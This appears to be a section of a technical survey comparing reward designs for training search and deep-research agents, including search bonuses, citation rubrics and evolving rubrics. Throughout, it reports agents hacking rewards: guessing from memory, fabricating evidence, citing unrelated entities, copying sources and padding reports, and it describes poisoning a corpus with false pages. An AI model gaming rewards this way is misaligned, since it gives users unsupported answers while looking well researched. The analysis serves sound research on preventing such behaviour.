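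Later report recipes kept the capped search reward. *DEEPRUBRIC* raises the cap from three to six and counts page visits and scholarly lookups as well as searches. *Dr.Credit* (2026) gives its capped count a weight of 0.05, compared with 0.70 for the rubric and 0.15 for citations, and sets the whole reward to zero if there is no report. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists a softer alternative from ReZero, in which the *k*-th retry adds γ<sup>*k*−1</sup>, so each retry earns less than the one before. With γ = 0.5, the total cannot exceed 2.

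LexiHorizon makes its bonus depend on the answer. If *N* is the number of tool calls and *R*<sub>acc</sub> the score for the answer, at most 0.9, the bonus is

$$\min(0.005N,\ 0.15)\times R_{\text{acc}}$$

The bonus for a fully correct answer stops growing at 30 calls, where it reaches 0.135. A wrong answer gets no bonus, so the agent cannot raise its reward by searching alone. Each detected repetition subtracts 0.05, more than ten times what one extra call can add.

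Nong and colleagues did not train a version without the bonus, but their other experiments suggest that it had limited influence. When they halved the context limit from 128,000 to 64,000 tokens and kept the same reward, rollouts began to hit the limit and tool use then fell sharply. Only 67% of rollouts ended with a valid answer, compared with almost 100% at the longer limit. With the longer limit, removing old search results from the context raised the average number of tool calls from 29.5 to 54.9. Most of that increase is above the number of calls at which the bonus stops growing.

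### How a tiny penalty becomes a large one

A small charge per search looks harmless because it is much smaller than the reward for a correct answer. GRPO can remove that safeguard. Suppose four rollouts are all correct, and a charge of 0.01 for each search beyond the first leaves them with rewards of 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. The mean is 0.985 and the standard deviation about 0.011, so the advantages are

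$$+1.34,\quad +0.45,\quad -0.45,\quad -1.34$$

In a group with two right and two wrong answers, each right answer gets an advantage of only +1. So saving three searches on a question the agent always solves has a larger effect than correctly answering a question it solves half the time. Reducing the search penalty to 0.001 doesn't help, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor.

Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *TAR*, prove the general result. If all rollouts in a group have the same basic reward and rollout *i* has search cost *z<sub>i</sub>*, a penalty with weight β gives

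$$A_i = -\frac{z_i - \text{mean}(z)}{\text{std}(z) + \epsilon/\beta}$$

Here ε is the small constant that prevents division by zero. The weight β matters only if it is small enough to make ε/β comparable to the spread in costs.

The problem is much smaller in groups that mix correct and incorrect answers. With rewards of 1.00, 0.97, 0 and 0, the two correct rollouts get advantages of +1.03 and +0.97. Dropping groups in which every answer is correct therefore avoids the problem. As with WebSailor's filter, the test has to be correctness rather than the spread in total reward. Another option is to stop dividing by the standard deviation, as Tongyi DeepResearch did, which leaves advantages between −0.015 and +0.015 in the first example.

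A bonus can cause the same problem. LexiHorizon also divides by the standard deviation. If four fully correct rollouts make 10, 12, 14 and 16 tool calls, the one with 16 gets +1.34 and the one with 10 gets −1.34, even though both answers are fully correct.

When every rollout is correct, rewarding the one with the fewest searches may reward the model for guessing from memory. Training then makes the model more likely to guess and less likely to search, including on questions where its guess would be wrong.

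### When a search penalty helped and when it hurt

Xu, Wei and colleagues tested several penalties on questions about images, with at most two rounds of search. All runs started from the same 9-billion-parameter model. One penalty came from *MMSearch-R1* (2025), which discounts the reward for a correct answer if the agent searched. Another deducts a percentage for each query.

| Reward | Questions searched | Accuracy |
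|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 98.7% | 53.3% |
| 5% discount for any search | 42.9% | 50.5% |
| 10% discount for any search | 44.9% | 50.5% |
| 30% discount for any search | 41.0% | 50.1% |
| 1% deduction per query | 46.8% | 49.4% |
| 15% deduction per query | 40.1% | 48.7% |

The 5% discount more than halved the search rate, and making it six times as large had almost no further effect, as the proof predicts for groups in which every answer is correct. In terms of expected reward, a discount this small should rarely deter a useful search. If the agent is right half the time without searching, a search is worthwhile once it raises that chance above 52.6%. The results for the per-query deduction are weaker evidence for the proof because Xu, Wei and colleagues computed that method's advantages with a different denominator.

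Their own method penalizes a correct rollout only if its searches seem to have contributed little. They measure how likely the model is to produce its final answer with and without the record of its searches and reasoning. If removing the record lowers the average likelihood per token by less than 15%, the rollout loses reward. The trained agent searched on 79.0% of questions and scored 53.2%, so it searched about a fifth less with almost no loss in accuracy. On a larger model, the method cut the search rate from 95.5% to 75.9% while accuracy rose from 55.2% to 55.6%.

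The measure is a rough guide to whether a search was needed. In a separate test on rollouts below the threshold, removing the record still lowered the model's accuracy by 55 to 60 percentage points. A simpler version based only on how likely the answer was without the record did nearly as well, so the useful signal may be how easily the model could have guessed the answer.

Xie and colleagues had much better results with a pure cost penalty on long searches. SlimSearcher compares each correct rollout with the cheapest correct one in its group. If the cheapest made *C*<sub>min</sub> tool calls and another made *C*, the latter's reward is multiplied by

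$$\frac{2}{1+e^{\delta}}, \qquad \delta = \frac{C - C_{\min}}{C_{\min}}$$

When the successful run with the fewest calls makes 10, a successful run with 15 keeps 76% of its reward and one with 20 keeps 54%. A second factor of the same form penalizes the number of tokens, and wrong answers earn zero. Training started from Tongyi DeepResearch, which was fine-tuned on efficient successful runs before reinforcement learning. Each cell gives accuracy and the average number of tool-call rounds.

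| Benchmark | Original model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| xbench-DeepSearch | 71.3%, 14.3 | 77.0%, 10.2 | 79.0%, 5.9 |
| BrowseComp | 41.0%, 63.7 | 42.8%, 61.3 | 44.7%, 47.6 |
| GAIA | 68.2%, 20.6 | 66.0%, 21.8 | 70.9%, 10.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 35.8%, 23.9 | 36.6%, 27.2 | 37.6%, 19.8 |

Reinforcement learning reduced the number of rounds on every benchmark and raised accuracy by 1 to 5 points. Rewarding correctness alone would probably have produced some of the accuracy gain. The drop in rounds is harder to attribute to a correctness reward, since the comparable stage in other projects usually lengthened searches. Controlling tool use through the prompt lowered accuracy on all four benchmarks.

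The same method did worst of all in the tests by Xu, Wei and colleagues. Accuracy fell from 53.3% to between 42.7% and 43.8%, and the agent searched on only about a third of questions. SlimSearcher's formula may explain why. If one rollout answers correctly from memory, *C*<sub>min</sub> is zero and δ becomes enormous for any rollout that searched, because only a tiny constant keeps the denominator above zero. Every correct rollout that searched then gets almost no reward, like a wrong answer. Correct answers from memory should be rare on BrowseComp, where even the correct rollout with the fewest calls usually makes many, but common on short questions about images. The version that Xu, Wei and colleagues tested has an additional weight and may treat zero differently, so this explanation is a conjecture.

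Two other designs vary the search incentive by question. *SAAS* (2026) penalizes any search on a question that the current model can answer from memory. On other questions, it penalizes only searches beyond the number in the shortest successful rollout. *AutoSearch* (2026) finds the earliest step at which the agent could have answered correctly and gives the highest total reward for stopping there. If the agent never reaches a correct answer, every search step earns a small positive reward, which encourages it to keep searching.

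## Citation-aware rubrics: checking the evidence behind a short answer

Neither a search count nor a correctness check shows that an answer is based on what the agent found. *Chaining the Evidence*, from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, identifies two ways to earn a correctness reward without doing the research. An agent can follow only a few of the question's clues, or it can make up a fact that happens to be right. The paper's method, C-GRPO, gives a correct answer a higher reward when the agent cites pages that support the steps leading to it.

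### Right answers with missing evidence

One training question asks which body took over a scenic riverside road in the early 1970s. Its clues start with a charity that funds three health organizations and lead through a hospital to a city known for its stone buildings, then to a bus station, a highway and the road. An agent trained with plain GRPO gave the correct answer, the St. Lawrence Parks Commission, after 21 rounds, but never identified the city as Kingston, Ontario. Its last reasoning step considered Ottawa and St. Paul, then concluded that a citation for the road's transfer was enough. A reward that checks only whether the final answer is correct gives this rollout a score of 1.

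The same habit fails on harder questions. One BrowseComp question describes two married spies and asks for the nationality of a journalist whom one of them helped with a novel. After 37 rounds, the GRPO agent had identified neither spy. It settled on David Ignatius, an American columnist who writes spy novels, and answered "American", but the journalist was Australian.

Incomplete evidence is common even in successful rollouts. For *EG-GRPO*, researchers at Renmin University and Ant Group sampled eight rollouts on each of 320 training questions. The median correct rollout had retrieved support for only 42% of the facts behind the question, compared with 26% for the median wrong one. Some of these facts, such as that a European tour visited Europe, hardly need a search, so the figures may overstate the problem. In *STAMP*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that rollouts whose cited pages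 supported none of the entities or relations they were meant to find still gave the right answer 18.0% of the time. *SOAR* (2026) describes a case in which Search-R1 fabricated the evidence it had failed to retrieve and still answered correctly.

The questions often allow shortcuts. In *FORT-Searcher*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a single clue may be distinctive enough to give the answer away, or one page may cover several clues. The question may contain a name or number that the agent can search for directly, or the model may remember the answer. On one public set of training questions, successful runs averaged about 50 retrieval calls, but the answer first appeared after an average of only 2.5 rounds. In 20% of those runs, the model named the answer before any retrieved text contained it.

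### How C-GRPO scores the evidence

Before training, a language model splits each question into statements about single facts, with placeholders for entities that the question describes but does not name. For the highway question, one statement would be that city X's public transit serves a royal military school. BrowseComp questions yield about ten statements each. The model works from the question alone, so C-GRPO does not need the stored list of entities that E-GRPO uses.

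After each rollout, a program and a judge model score the final response in three steps:

1. The judge looks for an explicit name for every placeholder. A statement stays in play only if the response names all its entities. The names do not have to match those used to build the question.
2. The program collects what the agent retrieved from the pages it cites, up to 20 of them, and the judge decides whether this text fully supports each remaining statement. The limit stops the agent from raising its score by citing a mass of pages.
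3. The program links statements that share an entity and keeps only those connected to the final answer through other supported statements.

The third step stops an agent from earning reward for cited facts that don't lead to the answer. For example, an agent could name Chicago as the stone-built city and cite a page about its great fire. The page supports the statement about the fire, but no page will connect Chicago to the bus station in the chain of facts leading to the answer, so the statement earns no reward.

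The score is the share of all statements that pass the three steps. Dividing it by the highest share in the group gives a normalized score *ŝ*, and the reward is

$$R_i = \begin{cases} (1-\alpha) + \alpha\,\hat{s}_i & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong, malformed or too long} \end{cases}$$

The team sets the weight α to 0.3, so a correct answer earns between 0.7 and 1. Wrong answers earn nothing for evidence, whereas E-GRPO gives partial credit only to wrong answers.

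How strongly this discourages a shortcut depends on the other rollouts in the group. Suppose a correct shortcut supports half as many statements as a fully researched answer. In a group of four, its advantage is:

| Other three rollouts | GRPO | C-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| One fully researched, two wrong | +1.00 | +0.83 |
| All fully researched | 0 | −1.73 |

If the only successful attempt in a group used the shortcut, dividing by the standard deviation cancels its lower reward, and training reinforces it exactly as plain GRPO would. C-GRPO therefore does little to discourage lucky guesses on the hardest questions. It mainly affects questions that the agent already solves in several ways, where plain GRPO gives little or no signal.

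Judging errors matter most in those same groups, because when every answer is correct and the evidence scores are close, one mistake can determine which rollout training reinforces. In a human check of ten rollouts, the judge was right about 97.7% of entities and 95.1% of support decisions. If errors in support decisions were independent, about 40% of rollouts with ten statements would contain at least one.

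### Why wrong answers earn no evidence credit

If citations alone earned reward, an agent could get partial credit for a plausible wrong answer by citing pages about it. Rewarding citations only when the answer is correct prevents this.

The team tested the alternative of giving evidence credit to every rollout. Some wrong rollouts then got positive advantages, as can happen with E-GRPO. This happened especially early in training, when many rollouts hit the length limit and get zero reward.

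The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter model on BrowseComp, BrowseComp-ZH, xbench-DeepSearch and GAIA. A weight of 0 is plain GRPO, and the last two rows use a weight of 0.3.

| Training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start only | 14.1 | 16.6 | 44.3 | 46.0 |
| Weight 0 | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| Weight 0.1 | 13.0 | 18.0 | 46.0 | 46.3 |
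| Weight 0.3 | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 |
| Weight 0.5 | 17.0 | 20.8 | 49.3 | 42.4 |
| No connection check | 15.1 | 20.8 | 47.7 | 44.0 |
| Evidence credit for wrong answers too | 13.3 | 14.0 | 40.3 | 40.8 |

Crediting wrong answers erased the method's gains and left the agent below plain GRPO on every test. The team also observed that, without the connection check, the agent learned to hack the reward by finding entities that fitted isolated statements but had nothing to do with its answer.

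The team suspects that a weight of 0.5 distracts the agent from finding the right answer, and the reward formula makes this plausible. At a weight of 0.3, a shortcut that is right half the time but has no supported statements earns 0.35 on average. A fully documented search earns the same if it succeeds 35% of the time. At a weight of 0.5, the search matches the shortcut by succeeding only 25% of the time, so the agent can give up more correct answers for better documentation.

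### How much of the gain holds up

These tests allow 128,000 tokens, twice the limit used in training. Plain GRPO raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average from 22.8 to 27.8 at the training limit, but lowered it from 30.3 to 28.7 at 128,000 tokens. The GRPO agent made fewer tool calls as training went on, while the C-GRPO agent's calls rose after an initial drop. The team attributes GRPO's weak results at the longer limit to shortcuts. Another possible cause is that overlong rollouts received zero reward, which could have taught the agent to stop early regardless of the quality of its evidence.

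More direct evidence comes from BrowseComp questions that all the 30-billion-parameter agents solved. On these, the C-GRPO agent's responses satisfied an average of 5.2 of 10.1 statements, compared with 4.0 for GRPO and 4.5 after the cold start. C-GRPO training raised the number of satisfied statements as intended, but the agent's correct answers still documented only about half of what the questions required.

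The benefit also carried over to reports. On DeepResearch Bench, the 30-billion-parameter model scored 37.51 after the cold start, 39.30 with GRPO, 36.12 with E-GRPO and 41.99 with C-GRPO. These scores include a cold-start baseline, which WebSailor-V2's result on the same benchmark lacks, so they show that reinforcement learning on short answers can improve reports. C-GRPO's largest component gain was in insight, which rose from 28.85 to 35.87. The other components are comprehensiveness, instruction-following and readability, so the scores do not show whether the reports' citations became more accurate.

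Other groups have found smaller gains on short answers, or none. In the original comparison, C-GRPO beat GRPO by an average of 6.0 points with the 30-billion-parameter model and the longer limit. Xu, Xu and colleagues trained the same base model on their own data and got a combined accuracy of 23.6% with C-GRPO and 24.1% with GRPO. In the *EG-GRPO* experiments, C-GRPO beat GRPO by 1.8 points.

In both reruns, plain GRPO clearly improved on the cold start at 128,000 tokens, unlike in the original work. So much of C-GRPO's original advantage may have come from avoiding a decline that does not always occur. All these scores are low by current standards. Deng and colleagues report 83.3% on BrowseComp for an agent similar in size to the larger C-GRPO agent, which scored 24.8%.

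### Crediting the search that found the evidence

C-GRPO still reinforces pointless searches in a well-documented rollout as much as useful ones. Xu, Xu and colleagues found that 83.5% of steps in correct rollouts produced no required evidence, while 7.0% of steps in wrong rollouts produced some. Two methods from October 2026 reward individual searches for the facts they uncover.

*EG-GRPO* uses a list of required facts saved when the question was generated. For each fact, a judge finds the first retrieved item that supports it. If there are ten facts, the turn that retrieved the item gets 0.1 for each new fact, whether or not the final response cites the item. Earlier turns also get credit, reduced by 5% for each turn in between.

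The method then compares each turn with others on the same question that began with the same facts already found. If there are too few, it widens the comparison to turns that began with the same number of facts, and then to all turns. This gives a step advantage *A<sup>S</sup>*, which it adds to the ordinary one:

$$A_{i,t} = A_i + 0.5\,\text{clip}(A^S_{i,t},\,-5,\,5)$$

If a failed rollout has an advantage of −0.58 and one of its searches has a step advantage of +1.5, the total for that search is +0.17, so training reinforces the search even though the rollout failed. This need not conflict with C-GRPO's finding that evidence credit for wrong rollouts does harm. In C-GRPO, the credit also made the wrong answer more likely, whereas *EG-GRPO* can reinforce a search separately from the answer that followed it. *STAMP*, by contrast, shrinks the penalty on a useful search by at most 10% and never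 turns it into a reward.

The table gives average accuracy over the five tests in the *EG-GRPO* experiments.

| Model size | GRPO | C-GRPO | STAMP | EG-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 27.3 | 28.6 | 28.2 | 32.3 |
| 30 billion | 30.6 | 32.5 | 32.7 | 34.3 |

The smaller model's gain came largely from GAIA, where EG-GRPO scored 45.9 and GRPO 34.8. Raising the step advantage's weight from 0.5 to 1 reduced the GAIA score to 37.2, so too much emphasis on collecting facts hurt performance here as well.

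*KnowGPO* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also compares searches that start from the same known facts, but credits only the facts a search uncovers immediately. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it reached 38.8% accuracy on BrowseComp-ZH, compared with 32.9% for GRPO, and 40.2% on GAIA, compared with 35.0%. It beat GRPO by 2 points on each of two versions of xbench-DeepSearch. The paper does not compare it with C-GRPO.

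The judge's instructions exclude facts that appear only in the agent's thoughts, unless they are common knowledge, so that the agent cannot earn credit from memory. However, another rule in the instructions accepts definite statements in the thoughts as evidence, so the agent may still earn some credit this way.

Chen and colleagues also tried giving a search credit for discoveries made after it, much as *EG-GRPO* does, but their BrowseComp-ZH score fell by 6.0 points. *EG-GRPO* includes no run with immediate credit only, so it is unclear why the version with delayed credit worked there.

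Another ablation by Chen and colleagues gives reason for caution about small differences. With the step weight set to zero, KnowGPO's formula reduces to plain GRPO, yet that run scored 28.0 on the newer xbench-DeepSearch version, while the run labelled GRPO scored 34.0. They attribute the differences to grouping by known facts, but grouping has no effect in the formula at that weight. Ordinary variation between runs is a likelier explanation, and it makes the 2-point gains on xbench-DeepSearch unconvincing. The same two runs differed by only about a point on BrowseComp-ZH and GAIA, where KnowGPO's gains were larger.

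### When the cited page is wrong

A support check shows only that a page contains a claim, which may still be false. The instructions to C-GRPO's judge do not mention source reliability. In the printed rollout where the C-GRPO agent solves the spy question, the agent cites a fan-edited wiki for several facts and a personal blog for one. The question describes a spy who blew his cover to a group of foreign officers. The agent notes that its source instead describes a former acquaintance recognizing him, but cites it anyway.

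The judge also reads only material from pages that the agent cites, so an agent can leave out a page that contradicts its answer. *SearchAtlas* (2026) describes an agent that fixed on Bruno Mars and his duo Silk Sonic without supporting evidence. It kept collecting evidence about them even after retrieving facts that conflicted with the question.

During training, the correctness requirement gives some protection against false pages, because the agent gets no reward if a false page leads it to a wrong final answer. The requirement does not protect the intermediate facts, because the names in them need not match the stored ones. Once the agent is in use, there is no stored answer to check against.

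In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) measured how easily false pages mislead search agents, although they did not test C-GRPO. They added paraphrased copies of a false claim to a Wikipedia corpus and left the passage with the true answer in place. Eight copies overturned 58% to 73% of the answers agents had previously got right. The rate was 66% for Search-R1 and 61% for the model it was trained from. Every copy would pass a check that tests only whether a cited page supports the claim.

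The copies worked mainly by crowding out the true passage and leading agents to stop searching early. Agents that retrieved the true passage adopted the false answer in 25% to 34% of cases, compared with 70% to 85% when they did not retrieve it. Judging the cited pages more carefully would therefore miss much of the problem, because the page with the true passage is often not among them.

The remedy proposed by Yang and colleagues gives full reward for a correct answer only if the agent retrieved the original passage, and subtracts a penalty λ for a wrong answer. Declining to answer earns 0, or 1 if they have removed the evidence from the corpus. If the agent has the original passage, answering pays only when its chance *p* of being right satisfies

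$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ at 0.5, the threshold is one in three. The agent earns a separate bonus for retrieving the original passage and the pages leading to it, regardless of its answer. Combined with a cold start on examples of searching past false copies, this cut the share of overturned answers to between 29% and 31% for a 7-billion-parameter model. The training depends on knowing which passage is the original. Yang and colleagues knew this because they built the corpus variants themselves, but anyone training on the live web would have to identify the original for every question.

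## DR Tulu: rubrics that change during training

C-GRPO can withhold credit for the citations in a wrong answer because it has a stored answer to check against. Reports have no stored answer, so their reward depends on the criteria and who writes them. In DR Tulu, a language model writes criteria for each question before training and adds more during training after comparing the agent's own reports. Shao and colleagues call this reinforcement learning with evolving rubrics. A revised version of their preprint, *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics for Deep Research*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

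After the cold start, the agent trained on about 9,000 requests for long answers. About 5,000 came from users of search-assisted chatbots or OpenScholar, a scientific-literature assistant, and 4,000 came from an existing dataset that already had rubrics. GPT-4.1 wrote the new criteria, and the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini applied them. The first 1,900 training steps took 25 days on 16 GPUs. More GPUs would not have sped this up, because the outside services the agent called during rollouts limited the rate of requests.

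The table shows how the agent's scores changed on four report benchmarks. ScholarQA-CS2 and ResearchQA cover scientific literature, HealthBench covers health questions, and DeepResearch Bench covers many kinds of research tasks. The scores for the final release, after 4,000 steps, come from the project's model card, rl-research's *DR Tulu 8B*.

| Benchmark | After cold start | After 1,900 steps | After 4,000 steps |
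|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 72.3 | 86.8 | 88.3 |
| HealthBench | 38.1 | 50.2 | 52.8 |
| ResearchQA | 68.5 | 74.3 | 75.7 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 39.0 | 43.4 | 45.4 |

The average rose from 54.5 to 65.6, and 9.2 of those 11.1 points came in the first 1,900 steps.

### Scoring a report against its rubric

The rubric score is the weighted sum of the judge's marks divided by the total of the positive weights. Take a rubric with two criteria for good content, each with a weight of 1, and one for a fault, with a weight of −1. A report meets the first criterion fully and the second by half, and it also commits the fault:

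$$S = \frac{1 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.5 - 1 \times 1}{1 + 1} = 0.25$$

Without the fault, the same report would score 0.75. A report that did nothing except commit the fault would score −0.5.

The judge reads the question, the final report and one criterion at a time, with instructions to assess only that criterion. It does not get the agent's search results or the text of the sources. It can tell whether a report names a particular clinical trial, but it cannot look up whether that was the right trial, so the criterion has to include that information.

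Shao and colleagues distinguish between descriptive and assertive criteria. "The response should discuss benchmarks" is descriptive, and a report can satisfy it by discussing benchmarks that do not exist. An assertive criterion names the benchmarks that the report should mention. Writing an assertive criterion requires knowledge of the subject, and a language model working from memory may lack that knowledge or have an outdated version of it.

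### Starting criteria from a web search

Before training, a program searches the web using the question as the query. GPT-4.1 reads the question and the retrieved documents, then writes the starting criteria, which remain in use throughout training. For the 4,000 questions that came with rubrics, the team used those rubrics instead of generated criteria.

Searching made the criteria more specific. Only 22% of the criteria GPT-4.1 wrote from memory were assertive, compared with 56% of the search-based ones and 52% of those added during training. Another OpenAI model with web access then checked the facts in the assertive criteria, scoring those written from memory at 94%, the search-based ones at 97% and those added during training at 100%. The model was instructed not to lower the score for a claim it could find no evidence about, so 100% means it found no errors, but some of the facts may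 remain unconfirmed.

An error in a criterion matters more than an error in a single report. If a criterion names the wrong trial, every report that names the right one loses marks, and training pushes the agent towards the mistake each time the question comes up.

### New criteria from comparing reports

A starting rubric can contain only what one search turned up. If the agent finds an important study on its fourth search, the rubric can't credit it. The rubric also can't cover every bad habit the agent might develop.

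At each training step, the agent writes several reports on the same question. GPT-4.1 then reads the reports, their search results and the current criteria, and writes up to five new criteria. Positive criteria describe a strength or a newly found fact that the rubric does not yet cover, and negative criteria describe a fault. According to its prompt, GPT-4.1 should write criteria that distinguish the reports from one another, use negative criteria only for active mistakes rather than missing content, and avoid writing the same point as both a strength and a fault. It should add nothing if the current rubric already covers the differences between the reports.

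The judge scores the same reports against the enlarged rubric, so a new criterion affects the reward immediately. GPT-4.1 therefore chooses criteria after reading the answers. Its prompt includes no instruction to verify facts that a report introduces, so if one rollout repeats a false claim from a web page, that claim could become a positive criterion for the others.

The list would grow without limit if the program kept every addition. After each round it computes how much the marks for each added criterion vary across the reports, drops those with no variation and keeps a fixed number of those that vary most. The starting criteria are exempt. In this invented example, four reports on a disease compete and there is room for two added criteria:

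| Criterion | Marks for the four reports | Standard deviation | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the 2024 trial | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | yes |
| Pastes in source text (a fault) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.43 | yes |
| Explains the trial's limits | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.22 | no |
| Defines the disease | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | no |

The rule suits GRPO because a criterion that every report meets has no effect on the advantages but still requires a call to the judge each time. But variation is a poor measure of importance, and the rarer a hack is, the more easily the buffer loses the criterion against it. If one report in eight has a fault, scores on the criterion against it have a standard deviation of 0.33, so a full buffer would drop that criterion in favour of any on which the reports split evenly.

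When a negative criterion works, the program eventually drops it because the scores stop varying. This happens, for example, once no report on a question contains pasted text. If the pasting returns, the rubric doesn't penalize it until GPT-4.1 identifies it again, unless one of the starting criteria happens to cover it.

Each question's rubric changes slowly. The first 1,900 steps went through the training questions 6.8 times, so each rubric had only about seven rounds of additions. But each round uses the latest reports, so the criteria in use fit the agent's current behaviour fairly well.

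### The citation and format terms

Three smaller terms supplement the rubric score: the capped count of searches, a citation term and a format term. All have small weights.

To compute the citation term, a judge model splits the report into claims. It gives each claim with citations a support mark *r* of 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on how fully the cited snippets support the claim, and a relevance mark *p* of 1 or 0. The two marks combine as an F1 score, with *r* as recall and *p* as precision.

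For a claim without citations, the judge decides whether it needs one. If it does, the claim scores 0, and if it does not, the claim scores 1. The citation term combines the average over all claims with the share *V* of cited identifiers that belong to snippets the agent really retrieved:

$$r_{\text{cit}} = 0.6\,\overline{F_1} + 0.4\,V$$

Consider a report with four claims.

| Claim | Support | Relevance | F1 |
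|---|---|---|---|
| Cited and fully supported | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cited and partly supported | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Uncited, needs a citation | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Uncited, needs none | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average is 0.67. If the report cites four identifiers and the agent invented one of them, *V* is 0.75, and the citation term is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.70.

Giving full marks to claims that need no citation avoids penalizing a report for a plain introductory sentence, but it also lets the agent raise its score without improving the evidence. Adding four more statements too obvious to need a source raises the average to 0.83 and the citation term to 0.80. A report made up entirely of such statements scores 0.6 without citing anything. A report also earns the full 0.4 for valid identifiers if every identifier belongs to a retrieved snippet, even if none of the snippets supports the text.

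The format term checks whether three elements are present:

$$r_{\text{fmt}} = 0.5\,a + 0.3\,c + 0.2\,q$$

Here *a* is 1 if the report is inside the answer markers, *c* is 1 if it has at least one citation, and *q* is 1 if the agent issued at least one valid search query. An agent that answers from memory without citing anything still gets 0.5. WebDancer's format score, by contrast, is all-or-nothing. DR Tulu's format score reached 1.0 early in training. From then on it added the same amount to every rollout and had almost no effect.

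### Copied text and padding

The easiest way to maximize the citation term is to copy retrieved passages word for word, because each copied sentence scores 1. Shao and colleagues describe another hack that exploits the separate scoring of content and citations. The agent writes one very long paragraph to satisfy the rubric, then appends many irrelevant statements with good citations. Suppose the paragraph has ten claims that average 0.5 on the citation F1. Adding twenty copied facts raises the average to 0.83. The rubric score stays the same because no criterion measures the relevance of the extra facts.

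DR Tulu uses negative criteria to discourage both hacks. If some reports paste in sources or pad the ending, GPT-4.1 can detect this and write a criterion against it, and those reports lose marks in the same training step. The evidence that this works is thin, because the paper presents the two hacks as short examples of what negative criteria can catch, without counting how many reports contained them or including a curve that shows a decline.

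The cold start may have taught the agent to copy its sources before the reward had any influence. One of the printed cold-start examples, a GPT-5 report on artificial intelligence in education, contains a 40-word cited sentence that matches the retrieved snippet except that it omits an abbreviation and the closing dates. In the surrounding text, GPT-5 repeatedly makes a point in its own words, then adds a cited sentence that restates the source.

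The trained agent writes similarly in a report on a gene variant, which the team printed from a separate test of 47 medical-genetics questions. For instance, it argues that the inheritance pattern of three disorders points to a dominant mechanism, then adds a cited sentence saying that disorders linked to the gene are autosomal dominant. The source supports the added sentence, but the inference that matters to a doctor is outside the citation markers. The citation term penalizes this only if the judge thinks the inference needs its own source. One printed report is not enough to establish how common the pattern is, but it suggests that negative criteria had not eliminated it.

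DR Tulu does not seem to have learned to pad its reports heavily. After 1,900 training steps, its reports on ScholarQA-CS2 averaged about 1,900 tokens, less than a third of the length of those from OpenAI's deep-research product. They had one citation for every 53 tokens, compared with one for every 81 in OpenAI's reports.

### Python code in a literature survey

The team plotted the effect of negative criteria in one toy experiment with a single question. They trained Qwen3-8B, without search tools or a cold start, to write a survey paper on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from retrieved documents. The starting rubric's only criterion was that the response should mention the first paper to propose the technique. One run kept only that criterion, and the other added evolving criteria.

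Some responses contained Python code. In the printed example, the model seems to have taken "survey" to mean a questionnaire. Its program loads a file of survey responses, removes duplicates and looks for similar answers, and the text after the code presents this as a survey of the field. In the run with evolving rubrics, GPT-4.1 wrote negative criteria about irrelevant code. As training went on, fewer responses contained code in that run than in the run with the fixed criterion.

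This shows that the mechanism can work, but under conditions that favour it. A rubric with one criterion about one citation does not assess relevance, and an ordinary fixed criterion requiring answers in prose might also have removed the code. The model also saw the same question at every step, so GPT-4.1 could revise the rubric each time. In the main run, each question came up about seven times in 1,900 steps.

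The code was also not really a reward hack, because it earned nothing under the starting rubric. The team describes it as a known habit of Qwen models, and the fixed criterion did nothing to discourage it. The citation term, by contrast, rewards copied text, so a negative criterion has to outweigh that reward, and the toy run does not test whether it can.

### How much the rubrics contributed

To compare ways of writing fixed rubrics, Shao and colleagues trained from the same intermediate cold-start model for 500 steps with each type. The general rubric was a single prompt that asked the judge to score any report on any question. The ICML version gives these averages over the four benchmarks:

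| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 54.7 |
| General rubric | 54.8 |
| Criteria written from memory | 55.6 |
| Criteria written after a search | 56.7 |

The paper says that training with the general rubric left the agent worse than before. That was true in the preprint, where the agent's score fell from 55.0 to 53.9. In the later figures, the general rubric made no difference on average.

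The preprint's breakdown of this average shows that the effect varied by benchmark. All three types of rubric raised ScholarQA-CS2 scores by between 7 and 10 points. The general rubric lowered scores on the other three benchmarks by 1.5 to 5.3 points, and criteria written from memory lowered them by 1.8 to 4.6. With search-based criteria, HealthBench and DeepResearch Bench scores stayed level and ResearchQA fell by 2.7. So searching first helped mainly by avoiding most of the losses on those three benchmarks.

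Two things may explain why even a crude rubric helped on ScholarQA-CS2. These runs used only questions from OpenScholar, which resemble that benchmark most closely. Also, half of the ScholarQA-CS2 score measures citation precision and recall, which the citation term trains directly. In the final model, citation precision rose from 65.3 to 90.5 and recall from 51.6 to 71.6. Each counts for a quarter of the score, so together they contributed 11.3 of the 16.0 points gained on this benchmark. Those 11.3 points account for about a quarter of the final model's average gain across all four benchmarks.

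The comparison of fixed and evolving criteria started from another intermediate model, which averaged 54.2. In the preprint, 650 steps with fixed, search-based criteria alone raised the average to 57.3, and adding evolving criteria raised it to 58.2. Most of the improvement therefore came from the fixed criteria and the smaller reward terms. Evolving criteria improved scores on three benchmarks but lowered the HealthBench score by 0.4 points. The ICML version reports a benefit of up to 2 points from evolving criteria.

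A gain of this size is close to the noise between evaluation runs. The team ran GPT-4.1 through the same search pipeline twice, and its scores on individual questions differed by an average of 17.1 points on HealthBench and 9.8 on ResearchQA. If the differences are roughly normal, the gap between two runs' overall scores has a standard error of about 0.7 points on HealthBench (900 questions) and 0.4 on ResearchQA (776 questions). These figures exclude variation between training runs, which the team did not measure.

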